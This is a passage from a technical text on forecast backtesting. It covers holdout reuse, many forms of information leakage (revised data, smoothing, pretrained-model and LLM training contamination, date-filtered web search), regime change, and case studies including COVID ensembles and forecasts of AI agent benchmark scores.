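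Bailey and colleagues object that holding back data removes recent data from the selection, that the held-back period may be too short to be conclusive, and that the researcher often knows roughly what happened in it. They also argue that holding back data ignores the number of trials. This last objection is wrong if the researcher uses the period only once, because the number of earlier trials can't affect a score that had no influence on the choice. The loss of recent data is also less serious than it seems, because the researcher can refit the chosen procedure to all the data before deployment.

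Their point about length is harder to answer. Thomas Wiecki of Quantopian advised users to hold back the latest six months, run the strategy on them once at the end, and discard it if it did badly. But a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 24 percent chance of earning less than the safe interest rate over six months, so discarding every strategy that did so would reject about a quarter of those this good. Forecast errors are usually less noisy than returns, but a few months of data are still enough to detect only a large difference. For a seasonal series, the period should cover a full year if possible. If the series is too short for that, nested selection makes better use of the data.

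Using the held-back period more than once turns it into selection data. If each useless candidate has a 10 percent chance of passing, a tester who tries up to seven independent ones, stopping when one passes, has a 52 percent chance of accepting one. Contest organisers face the same problem with public scores. Kaggle limits how often entrants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports the scores. Blum and Hardt, in *The Ladder* (2015), propose releasing a new score only when an entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin, so that entrants learn less from small, lucky gains. A company with several teams testing models on the same held-back data could also use this rule.

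If the chosen candidate does badly in the confirmation period, the forecaster can keep the existing method and run the new one alongside it. The coming months then serve as a new confirmation period whose outcomes nobody can have seen in advance.

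## How information from the future gets into a backtest

A confirmation period protects a score from selection bias but not from leakage, the use of information that was not available at the forecast origin. If a model's inputs contain later data in the period used for selection, they usually do in the confirmation period too, so the model looks good in both. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through a model's inputs from leakage through its weights, the numbers set by training. Leakage through inputs can affect any model, but the tester can usually find and fix it. Leakage through weights is a problem with models that someone else has trained on data the tester can't inspect.

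You can catch many input leaks by picking an origin, replacing every later value in the raw data with an absurd number such as one million, and rerunning the whole procedure. The forecasts from that origin should not change. This check can't detect revised figures or a biased choice of series, because those have already affected the raw data.

### Revised figures

Statistical offices often publish a first estimate within weeks and revise it for years as more complete data arrive. A file downloaded today contains the revised figures, so a backtest that uses it gives each past forecast better data than a forecaster had at the time.

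Suppose next quarter's growth equals half of this quarter's growth plus noise with variance 1, and first releases differ from the final figures by an independent error with variance 2. A backtest on final figures would show a mean squared error of 1. A forecaster who applied the same coefficient to first releases would have had a mean squared error of 1 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.5. Fitting the coefficient to first releases would remove some of the extra error, because the noisier input would get less weight.

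The published history of a seasonally adjusted series also contains information from the future, because the usual adjustment programs estimate the seasonal pattern with averages centred on each month, which draw on later years.

You can check whether a series gets revised by downloading it twice, a month or two apart, and comparing the values for the older dates. If those values have changed, the backtest needs vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood on past dates. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of vintages for US economic series, but many companies overwrite their records.

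In any one vintage, the newest values are first releases and the older ones have been revised, so a model is trained on cleaner inputs than it will have when it forecasts. Building each training row from the figures available on that row's date avoids this mismatch, but requires many vintages per forecast origin instead of one.

### Series chosen because they survived

A retailer that tests only on products it still sells leaves out the ones it withdrew, often because their sales had fallen. Suppose sales rose by 20 percent over a year for 50 products and fell by 20 percent for another 50, and the retailer then dropped half of the products whose sales fell. Sales of the 75 remaining products rose by 6.7 percent on average. A candidate that forecasts a 6.7 percent rise for every product has a mean squared error 11 percent lower than the naive forecast of no change on the remaining products,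 but 11 percent higher on all 100.

The tester should take the series from the catalogue as it stood at each forecast origin, and score a withdrawn product until its last day on sale. If every series in a dataset runs to the final date, withdrawn products may have been left out.

Choosing datasets after seeing the scores can be just as misleading. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Roque and others in which 46 percent of the models could each look like the best one, given a suitable choice of four datasets.

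### Inputs that would themselves need forecasting

A regression of insurance claims on rainfall needs a figure for next week's rain to forecast next week's claims. In a backtest, the actual rainfall is already on record, though it would not be available when making a real forecast. Economists call a forecast that uses the actual rainfall ex-post, and one that uses only a prediction of it ex-ante. The same problem arises with other inputs that aren't known in advance, such as competitors' prices, but not with calendar dates or prices the company has already set.

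The online lecture *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* measures the effect on ten years of weekly home-insurance claims. It compares ARIMA and the seasonal naive forecast with a regression on rainfall, the week number and the previous week's claims. The test covers 49 forecast origins in the last year, with a new fit every week.

| Forecast | RMSE, one week ahead | RMSE, four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
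| Regression with actual rain | 6.60 | 6.38 |
| ARIMA | 7.44 | 7.58 |
| Regression with predicted rain | 7.93 | 8.16 |
| Seasonal naive | 8.12 | 7.78 |

With actual rain, the regression has the lowest error at both horizons. With predicted rain, it ranks third one week ahead and last four weeks ahead. One week ahead, the two versions differ only in the rain input for the week being forecast. At longer horizons, the ex-post version (the one with actual rain) also received the actual claims from the week before each target, which is a separate leak.

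The predicted rain was the rain in the same week a year earlier. A weather service would predict better, at least for the first week, so the regression's one-week error in real use would probably lie between 6.60 and 7.93. With only 49 forecasts, it's unclear whether ARIMA is really better than the ex-ante regression. The regression's 95 percent intervals one week ahead were no wider with predicted rain than with actual rain, because the calculation treated the prediction as certain.

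The best test uses the weather forecast that a weather service issued on each date. Archives of these forecasts exist, but the older ones come from less accurate weather models, so the backtest slightly overstates the error to expect in live use.

### Smoothing and scaling before the split

Testers often smooth a noisy series first and divide it into training and test data afterwards. A random walk shows exactly what this can do, because no honest method can improve on the naive forecast's expected squared error of σ², the variance of the steps. Now add the centred three-point average as an input:

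sₜ = (yₜ₋₁ + yₜ + yₜ₊₁)/3.

This average contains the value to be forecast, and rearranging it gives

yₜ₊₁ = 3sₜ − yₜ − yₜ₋₁.

A linear regression on sₜ, yₜ and yₜ₋₁ therefore finds the coefficients 3, −1 and −1 and forecasts every value with zero error. In the twelve-value example, the values in periods 8, 9 and 10 are 112, 111 and 104, so the smoothed value for period 9 is 109. From origin 9, the regression forecasts 3 × 109 − 111 − 112 = 104, which is correct, while the naive forecast misses by 7.

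In real use yₜ₊₁ does not exist yet, so smoothing software typically averages just yₜ and yₜ₋₁. The regression's forecast then becomes 3(yₜ + yₜ₋₁)/2 − yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = (yₜ + yₜ₋₁)/2. Although the model's backtest was perfect, this forecast has an expected squared error of 1.25σ², which is 25 percent higher than the naive forecast's.

Most testers would be suspicious of a perfect score, but they may miss a partial leak. A centred five-point average reveals only the sum of the next two values, yet adding it as an input lets a regression cut the expected squared error to σ²/5.

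If the tester smooths the target as well, even the naive forecast appears to improve. The change from one smoothed value to the next is (yₜ₊₂ − yₜ₋₁)/3, with variance σ²/3, so the squared error falls by two thirds although the forecasts are no better. Forecasts should be scored against the raw values, which are what the user will face.

Filling gaps can leak future information in the same way. If yₜ is missing and the tester replaces it with the average of yₜ₋₁ and yₜ₊₁, a model given the filled value and yₜ₋₁ can calculate yₜ₊₁ as twice the filled value minus yₜ₋₁.

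Scaling usually does less harm. Subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the overall standard deviation doesn't change the forecasts of a least-squares regression with an intercept, because the coefficients compensate. Scaling can change a neural network's forecasts, however. If the tester scales a series to run from 0 to 1 using its overall maximum, and the network's output can't exceed 1, the network can never forecast above a peak that the series has not yet reached.

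The solution is to estimate every mean, maximum, seasonal pattern and smoothing weight only from data up to the origin, and to use trailing averages, which use no later values. The simulated random walks used to measure selection bias can also reveal leaks. If a candidate clearly beats the naive forecast on average over many of them, information from the future is leaking into the backtest.

### Features finished after the decision time

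A feature is an input computed from the raw data, such as last week's total sales. Its date in the table may not be the date it became available. Many databases label a weekly total with the Monday the week began. If the tester matches tables by date, a forecast made that Monday uses the total for the week that has just started.

Some fields get their values long after the date they describe. An insurer may flag a date as a storm day only after the claims come in, and an order system may keep only each order's current status. The test with absurd values would catch the weekly total, but it can't catch the storm flag unless the database records when someone set it.

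Each value needs two dates, one for the period it describes and one for when it became available, and the tester should match tables using the second. Removing inputs one at a time can also expose leaks. If the error doubles without a certain input, the tester should carefully check where that input came from before trusting its predictive power.

### Related series that cover the test dates

When a global model trains on many series, data from one can reveal the future of another. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid in 2024, in which Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast metro ridership with a model trained only on other series, such as bus and train ridership. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training data stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43 percent lower, when the training data continued through it.

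Ridership on different types of transport in one city is unusually closely related, so Meyer and colleagues tested for the effect in a more varied collection. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and used it to forecast the S&P 500, which was not in the training set. In one version the index data ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through the pandemic crash to December 2020. Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was about 217 points with the earlier cutoff and 190 with the later one, and the later data reduced the error in eight of ten runs. After 1 May, the errors were almost identical. This was a single, extreme event, but the leak came from less than 1 percent of the training observations.

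All series need the same cutoff date at each origin. Cutting the same number of values from the end of each series does not achieve this if the series end at different times, as they do in the M3 and M4 competitions. In cross-validation, purging helps only if the tester applies it by date across all the series.

### Pretrained time-series models

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network that its developer trains once on a huge collection of series. Users apply it to new series without refitting it. They can roll the forecast origin forward as usual, but the weights stay the same at every origin, and the training data may already include data from the test period.

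Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 of these models. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6 percent had never been used to train any of the models. For example, a dataset of Australian electricity demand was used to train Lag-Llama and Timer, but to test Chronos and TimesFM on unseen data. The tester has to compare the values in datasets, because names are a poor guide to overlap. A dataset called Elecdemand is part of the same Australian data divided by 1,000.

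#### Audits for memorisation

A model can forecast a smooth seasonal series accurately without having seen it, so a low error does not show that the model has memorised the series. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how efficiently a model adapts to the suspect dataset. It trains the model briefly on that dataset and divides the relative fall in error by the distance the weights have moved. A model that was already trained on the data should improve more for the same change in weights. Because models also adapt quickly to easy datasets, the audit compares the model with others that have not seen the data.

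Li and colleagues tested this on six models and 187 datasets, and report that it detected contamination better than ten methods adapted from research on language models. They relied on the developers' documentation to determine which datasets each model had been trained on, so any undeclared training data would count as clean.

Detecting contamination does not show how much it improved the score. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, estimated the improvement for Chronos, a family of models from Amazon, using daily records from US rain gauges. They compared 299 stretches of data, each matched value by value to Chronos's published training files, with 300 stretches from the same years at gauges outside those files. Each stretch had 512 days of history and 64 days to forecast.

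Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. Models from other developers that had apparently trained on neither group also did worse on them, which suggests those gauges were harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues put the upper limit on any advantage from training on the gauges at 5 to 6 percent of cross-entropy, an error measure based on the probability the model gave to the actual values. The limit is this low partly because the observed difference was in the opposite direction. The study could reliably detect only a true advantage of 11.5 percent or more.

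The usual error measures, such as MASE, could not have detected memorisation here. About 73 percent of days were dry, so the median forecast was usually zero, and Chronos models of different sizes had exactly the same MASE on at least 97 percent of the stretches.

The effect was probably small because Chronos was trained on each day of these records only about once. When Yang and colleagues added exact copies of some stretches to further training data, the models needed 8 to 80 exposures before they forecast those stretches detectably better than unseen ones, except Moirai, from Salesforce, which showed no effect even after 320. TimesFM, from Google, also improved on series when its training data contained only near-copies or blends of them, so related data may be a greater concern for that model.

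Other evidence suggests larger effects. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which Moirai outperformed a version retrained without a benchmark's training data on most of the affected datasets. But removing that data also removed useful examples of similar series, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memorisation.

#### Forecasts registered in advance

*TS-Arena* (2026) describes a platform that accepts forecasts only before the outcomes exist. For 15-minute electricity prices, for example, entrants receive the latest 1,000 values and have 14 minutes to submit forecasts for the next day. The platform rejects late entries and scores the rest once the actual values arrive. It also archives every version of the data, so researchers can check what was available at each date.

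The first published results, for 2025, come from a backtest rather than live registrations. Each model enters on its release date, which rules out memorisation as long as its weights have not changed since. Chronos-Bolt, released in November 2024, took part in nearly all of the roughly 5,000 rounds. Its larger version had a MASE of 0.723, 26 percent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.975. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy does not depend on having seen the test period.

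The platform has covered only 186 energy series so far, and models can't use inputs such as the weather. It also leaves out power generation from coal and gas, which is often zero for long periods and then spikes, so its rankings may not apply to series like these.

### Language models that forecast events

A language model backtested on past events may have read about their outcomes during training. In such a test, the tester asks the model for the probability of an event, such as a recession by December, and can grade the answer with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

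Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured the effect by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. From 1,646 resolved questions, they chose 988 on which an open model was uncertain. They then trained two copies of the model on news-style documents about these questions. The documents were the same for both copies, except that only one copy's stated the outcomes. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

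With no documents, the two copies scored about the same. One document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. These figures come from extra training of one model, so they may not apply to outcomes in a model's original training data.

Even a slight leak of the outcome can distort a score. If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, the remaining error is 1 − w times the error without the leak, so the Brier score falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − w)². Suppose the forecast without the leak is 40 percent for an event that then happens, which scores 0.36. Moving halfway to the outcome gives a forecast of 70 percent and a score of 0.09, a fall of 75 percent. The score improves most where the forecast would otherwise have been worst. With 64 documents, the improvement rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth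 of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

#### Search results with a date filter

Many forecasting systems also search the web. In a backtest, the tester usually restricts the search to pages published before the forecast date. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, tested whether this works. In September 2026 they recorded what four commercial search services returned for open prediction-market questions, repeating the searches every two days. They later reran the searches for 60 questions that had settled, using each service's date filter where it had a suitable one. A language model judged whether the results revealed the outcome, and Gemini 3.8 Flash used the results to make forecasts.

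| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered by date afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered by date afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered by date afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10 percent for the original recording mostly reflects false alarms and results that were already public. The score of 0.224 is a better comparison for the filtered services than the live market's Brier score of 0.176, because it comes from the same 60 questions. Forecasts from two of the services appeared to beat the market comfortably, but the market's score covers all 144 scored questions, and the 60 in this test may have been easier or harder. With the evidence recorded live, every model that Tao and colleagues tested did worse than the market.

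The filters failed mainly because web pages have unreliable dates. Only 36.8 percent of the recorded documents had a date, and Exa's filter let undated pages through. A site may also replace a match preview with the final score while the page keeps its original date. Even an archive of old pages can leak information from the future if today's search engine selects the results.

### Why a training cutoff does not settle the matter

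Developers often publish a cutoff date for their training data, and testing on later periods is a sensible precaution. Both the forecast origin and the outcome have to come after the cutoff. Suppose a model's training data run to April, and a tester asks it to forecast a June event as of January. The model can't have seen the outcome, but it has seen three months of news that a forecaster in January would not have had.

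The date may also be imprecise, since some developers give only a year. And it covers only the original training data, so later fine-tuning or a web search can still bring in newer information.

Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is not a reliable test for leakage either. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this test on questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. They split each model's questions at the median date, and four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier ones, by up to 0.061. This is probably because a model's information goes out of date, so it forecasts best just after its cutoff.

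A tester can also miss a real leak, because later data may be easier to forecast. Chronos had a cross-entropy about 8 percent lower on rain-gauge data recorded after its release than on earlier data from the same group of gauges, because the pattern of rainfall had changed. Equal scores before and after the release would therefore not have proved that the model was clean.

Testing on more questions would not solve the problem. Before the cutoff, the tester sees only the error the model would have made without the leak minus the benefit of the leak, and many combinations of the two fit the same scores. Zhang and Stadie therefore look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, where memorised outcomes end, because accuracy without a leak should fade gradually. In their experiment with a planted leak, the drop was 0.052 for the copy of the model that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the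 other copy. The larger drop was a useful warning, but it overstated the leak's true benefit, which averaged 0.024 per question. This was partly because reading so many outcomes, most of them "no", had made the copy worse on later questions.

The main test compared four leading models with models from other developers, and none of the four showed a significant drop at its own cutoff. But when Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with archived live forecasts from related OpenAI models, they found a drop of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, though with only 60 questions before that date. The smallest effects the main test could reliably detect were about 0.05 to 0.11, so smaller leaks remain possible in all four models.

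### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Leaks it prevents | Leaks that remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time data | Revised figures, late features, actual weather, missing failures | Careless preprocessing, model weights | Buying or storing old versions |
| Preprocessing within each origin | Smoothing, scaling and gap-filling | Revised figures, model weights | Computing time |
| Testing after the training cutoff | Outcomes in the weights | Anything in the inputs or search results | A short test, repeated for each new model |
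| Live testing | All of these, if forecasts are locked in advance | None | Waiting for the outcomes |

Preprocessing within each origin takes the least effort of these and should be standard. Recalculating a mean takes almost no time. A seasonal decomposition that takes one second per series would need about 100 hours for 1,000 series and 365 origins, but the work is easy to split across computers. A tester can also repeat the decomposition weekly, provided the deployed system will do the same.

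Point-in-time data can be impossible to get if nobody saved the old versions. A company without them can start saving daily copies now, and meanwhile add typical reporting delays and revision errors to its historical data. This gives only a rough estimate of how much later information distorts the backtest, but it is better than assuming there is no distortion.

The newest models, which people most want to compare, have the shortest test periods after their cutoffs. Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, so it could be tested on less than three months of *TS-Arena*'s test year and none of the summer. Each new model also needs a later test period than the last, and a fair comparison of several models has to start after the latest of their cutoffs.

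Live tests give the strongest evidence but can take years. Even when two models make very similar errors, detecting a 20 percent reduction in error variance takes about 95 forecasts. Collecting that many one-step forecasts takes about three months if they are daily and almost eight years if they are monthly. Testing many series at once helps, but the results all come from the same few months.

Tao and colleagues record the evidence live and replay it later, so researchers can compare any number of prompts and settings on the same evidence without searching again. But the recordings are expensive to collect, and the first batch has only 150 questions. They also go out of date, because a model released after the events may have learned the outcomes in training. Tao and colleagues left GPT-6.1 Sol out of their ranking for that reason, although its forecasts without search results showed no sign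 that it had learned the outcomes.

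## When the future differs from the period tested

A backtest with no leakage or selection bias can still lead to the wrong choice of model, because the process that generates the data may change after the last date in the data. A tester can find out how much a result depends on conditions staying the same, and can plan in case they change.

### How a sound backtest goes wrong

The simplest way for the future to differ from the period tested is for a trend to end. Suppose cases of a disease grow by 20 percent a week for two months. A candidate that extrapolates the growth makes no error, while the naive forecast, which repeats the latest count, misses by a fifth of that count. If cases then start to fall by 20 percent a week, the extrapolating candidate still forecasts growth and misses by two fifths of the latest count, twice the naive forecast's error. A backtest that ended before the peak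 would have favoured the wrong candidate for the weeks that followed.

Relationships between variables can also change, and a backtest reveals little about the effect if the inputs moved together throughout the test. Suppose two inputs have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If a model gives one input 0.5 too much weight and the other 0.5 too little, the mistake adds 0.5² + 0.5² − 2ρ × 0.5² = (1 − ρ)/2 to the expected squared error. With ρ = 0.95, it adds 0.025, which a backtest could hardly detect. If the correlation later becomes −0.75, the same mistake adds 0.875, or 35 times as much.

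Xue describes a change like this in German electricity prices. Between 2012–2014 and 2015–2017, wind and solar output rose sharply, and the correlation between the price at a given hour and the price 24 hours earlier fell from 0.70 to 0.51. But the correlation between daily changes in price and daily changes in net demand (demand minus wind and solar output) stayed between 0.76 and 0.81. In the later period, models built around net demand had an average squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.399 for the general-purpose model that had done best of 96 in the backtest. Xue designed the net-demand models when the later data already existed, though the economics of electricity might have suggested the same design in 2014.

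Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose hospital admissions would reach 1,000 without action, and officials respond to a forecast of f admissions with measures that prevent 0.3f of them. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 700 admissions and looks 300 too high, although it was right about what would have happened without the measures. Only a forecast of 1,000/1.3, or about 769, comes true. A backtest can't reveal this response because nobody acted on the candidate's forecasts in the past.

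Past data reflect what people did with older forecasts, which can favour the method already in use. If a shop's current method forecasts demand of 80 and the shop stocks 80 units, it sells 80 even if customers wanted 120. The current method gets a perfect score, while a better candidate that forecasts 120 gets an error of 40. Leaving out the days when the shop sold out would remove the busiest days from the test. Estimating the lost sales is better, and overstocking a few randomly chosen shops is better still, though the retailer has to pay for the unsold goods.

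### Errors that rise together and rankings that reverse

A change that raises every candidate's error, like the smoke season in Los Angeles, need not affect their ranking. The runner-up overtakes the winner only if the winner's error rises by more than the runner-up's and the difference exceeds the winner's original lead. For example, if candidate A's error rises from 10 in the backtest to 18, and candidate B's rises from 12 to 16, B becomes the better candidate. Whether or not the ranking reverses, a planner who held only enough spare stock for an average error of 10 will run short.

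After a large change, the backtest ranking can be almost unrelated to the later ranking. In Xue's synthetic series, the rank correlation between the 96 models' backtest errors and their later errors was only 0.08. Some models had a backtest error 19 percent higher than the winner's but a later error less than half the winner's.

An average over all origins can also hide a reversal that has already happened. In the twelve-value example, the naive forecast won with a mean absolute error of 3.78 against 4.61, but splitting the origins at the peak gives a different picture:

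| Origins | Naive forecast | Four-value average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7, before the peak | 3.42 | 5.38 |
| 8 and 9, from the peak on | 4.50 | 3.08 |

The naive forecast leads by this much partly because four of the six origins came before the peak. The four-value average would be the better choice if more than about 58 percent of future origins were like the last two. The forecaster has to judge how likely that is from knowledge of the series, because it can't be determined from six origins.

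### Many forecasts, few episodes

The twelve-value test has 18 errors for each candidate, but it covers only one rise and the start of one fall. Similarly, a test with hundreds of daily origins in a single boom or winter provides much less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

Suppose one candidate's average advantage over another varies from winter to winter with a standard deviation of 1, and the daily differences within a winter vary around that winter's average with a standard deviation of 3. With E winters and n independent forecasts in each, the standard error of the overall difference is

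√(1/E + 9/(E × n)).

All three tests in the next table have 120 forecasts:

| Winters | Forecasts in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.40 |

A tester who treated the 120 forecasts from one winter as independent would calculate a standard error of 3/√120 = 0.27, about a quarter of the true figure. More days from that winter would never reduce the true figure below 1. The Diebold-Mariano test doesn't solve this problem, because it measures the differences around that winter's own average, and we can't estimate how much winters differ from one winter's data.

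Before trusting a long backtest, the tester should count the episodes that could affect the candidates differently, such as recessions, price changes or cold winters. A ten-year test of daily forecasts may include only one recession.

### Whether past accuracy predicted later accuracy

#### Epidemic forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) tested whether giving more weight to the teams with the best records improved the combined forecast. The simplest alternative was the median of all the teams' forecasts.

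They scored each team over the previous 12 weeks by the weighted interval score, which is twice the average pinball loss over the quantiles in the forecast. They divided this by the score of a naive forecast to get a relative score r, kept the ten best teams, and gave each a weight proportional to exp(−θr). They re-estimated θ every week. If θ is 5, a team with a relative score of 0.6 gets 7.4 times the weight of a team with a score of 1.

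During development, from July 2020 to April 2021, weighting models by past accuracy improved both case and death forecasts. Ray and colleagues then froze their methods and tested them on forecasts made from May 2021 to March 2022. Weighting still improved death forecasts, but it made case forecasts worse. Leakage from revised figures can't explain the earlier success, because they calculated each week's weights using only the data available that week.

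The case forecasts went wrong around the peaks. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. Its weight rose, but it kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. Much the same happened to another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. Deaths were easier to forecast because they follow cases, so a model that used recent case numbers could predict when deaths would start to rise or fall. A few models therefore forecast deaths well for many months, and giving them more weight improved the combined forecast.

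The development period had nine months of data from every state, but only one winter wave. *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* also reports that weighting models by their past scores generally improved one-week-ahead forecasts, in a comparison that began in July 2020. Both results were probably correct for the periods tested.

In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) applied similar weights, based on the last two, four or six weeks, to three seasons of forecasts of US hospital admissions. The table shows the scores of four of their weighted forecasts for the national total, divided by the score of the unweighted median. A value below 1 means the weighted forecast did better than the median.

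| Weighted forecast | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Someone who chose the six-week median after its success in the first two seasons would have done worse in the third than with the unweighted median. The method that did best in the third season had more than doubled the error in the first. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may be the safest choice for now. The results for individual states are a little more encouraging, because both two-week versions beat the unweighted median in all three seasons, by 2 to 13 percent. But this is still evidence from only three seasons, however many states are included.

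#### Scores of language models

A company choosing a language model usually looks at its average score on a benchmark, even if the questions date from many years. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested whether more recent questions are a better guide. They ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering questions about news, and scored each model on each year's tasks. They then forecast the next year's score in three ways. The average of all earlier years had a mean absolute error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the latest year's score and 1.9 for Chronos-2, the pretrained time-series model.

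Choosing the model with the highest forecast accuracy led to the later best model more often when the forecast came from the latest year or Chronos-2 than from the average of past years. These two forecasts also roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy. The average failed worst on a task of classifying research papers by title. Using it meant choosing the same Llama model in all 11 test years, although a Qwen model was best in 10 of them. The Llama model had done better on the older papers, which still dominated the average.

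The monthly results show why a smaller forecast error does not always lead to a better choice. Using the latest month's score instead of the average reduced the forecast error by 20 percent, but it picked the best model less often. Thomas and colleagues separated out the mean error across all 19 models, which can't affect their ranking. Using the latest month reduced the remaining error by only 3 percent. Chronos-2 reduced it by 23 percent, and it did choose better.

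The experiment measures how much the date of the questions matters for models that already exist. It does not reproduce real choices from past years, since none of the models existed in 2012. Some models' training data may also have included the older material. Thomas and colleagues checked for this on a set of programming problems, using only problems newer than each model's training data, and the error of the latest month's score was still 39 percent lower than that of the average.

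### A forecast of AI agents and its outcome

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) used a backtest to help choose a method for forecasting how well AI agents would score on three benchmarks, then gave forecasts for January 2026. AI agents are language models that use tools to carry out tasks.

They compared six methods. Each starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. It then predicts the benchmark score directly or through a measure of general ability. One such measure is the Elo rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers. The other, called PC-1, is the combination of scores on several benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. The indirect methods have two steps:

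ability = c × input + d,

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × ability + f))).

The S-shaped curve in the second step keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100 percent. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first step only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored, and the second step to all models.

#### The backtest

The backtest used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, scientific knowledge and following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues split the models by release date into four roughly equal groups, then ran a rolling-origin backtest with an expanding window and three origins, one after each of the first three groups. The table gives the root mean squared error on frontier models, in percentage points.

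| Method | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date through PC-1 had the lowest error, but Pimpale and colleagues used the runner-up, release date through Elo. Nearly all the leading models had Elo ratings, but many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. The choice was reasonable because a 1.3-point difference across three origins and few frontier models could easily be due to chance.

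The backtest was much weaker evidence about the forecasts themselves. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts extended almost a year ahead. It also used ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, whereas the forecasts were for agents working through long tasks.

#### The forecasts and the actual scores

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for a simple agent, which gave every model the same basic tools, and for the best published agents. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and Cybench contains tasks from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench tests machine learning research, and a score of 1 represents the level of human experts.

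| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best agent | Actual best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The actual scores come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports the closest comparison for the simple agent on SWE-bench Verified, a February 2026 test in which every model used the same minimal agent. The best model solved 76.8 percent of the problems, 23 percentage points more than the forecast.

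The forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was therefore 6 points too high, and the other forecasts were well below the actual scores. The published forecasts still beat the naive forecast, which repeats the best scores from the end of 2024. They missed by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points on Cybench and 0.40 on RE-Bench, while the naive forecast would have missed by 9 points, 47 points and 0.52. Epoch AI also gives the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents, which were slightly worse than the published forecasts on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, missing by 7 and 20 points, but much better on RE-Bench, missing by 0.03.

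Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted their methods almost entirely to models from before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. All six methods extrapolated from those older models, so the backtest could not have shown which would forecast best after the change.

They also forecast that the best agents would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The top score was 97 percent by 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, so agents reached 90 percent within the interval. But that score came from a simple agent, and they had forecast that simple agents would reach 90 percent in January 2028.

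By then the benchmark had become a poor measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. About 82 of them had faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. The leading models that OpenAI checked could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. A model that solves 97 percent of the 500 problems fails 15, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of the later rise in scores may therefore come from models having seen the answers, and a forecast of programming ability should not be expected to predict that part.

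#### What one outcome can show

The outcome shows that the forecasts were useful and mostly too low. It is weak evidence on whether Elo was the right choice, because Pimpale and colleagues did not publish forecasts for the same benchmarks from the other five methods. The three benchmarks also are not three independent tests, since the same new models raised the scores on all of them in the same year.

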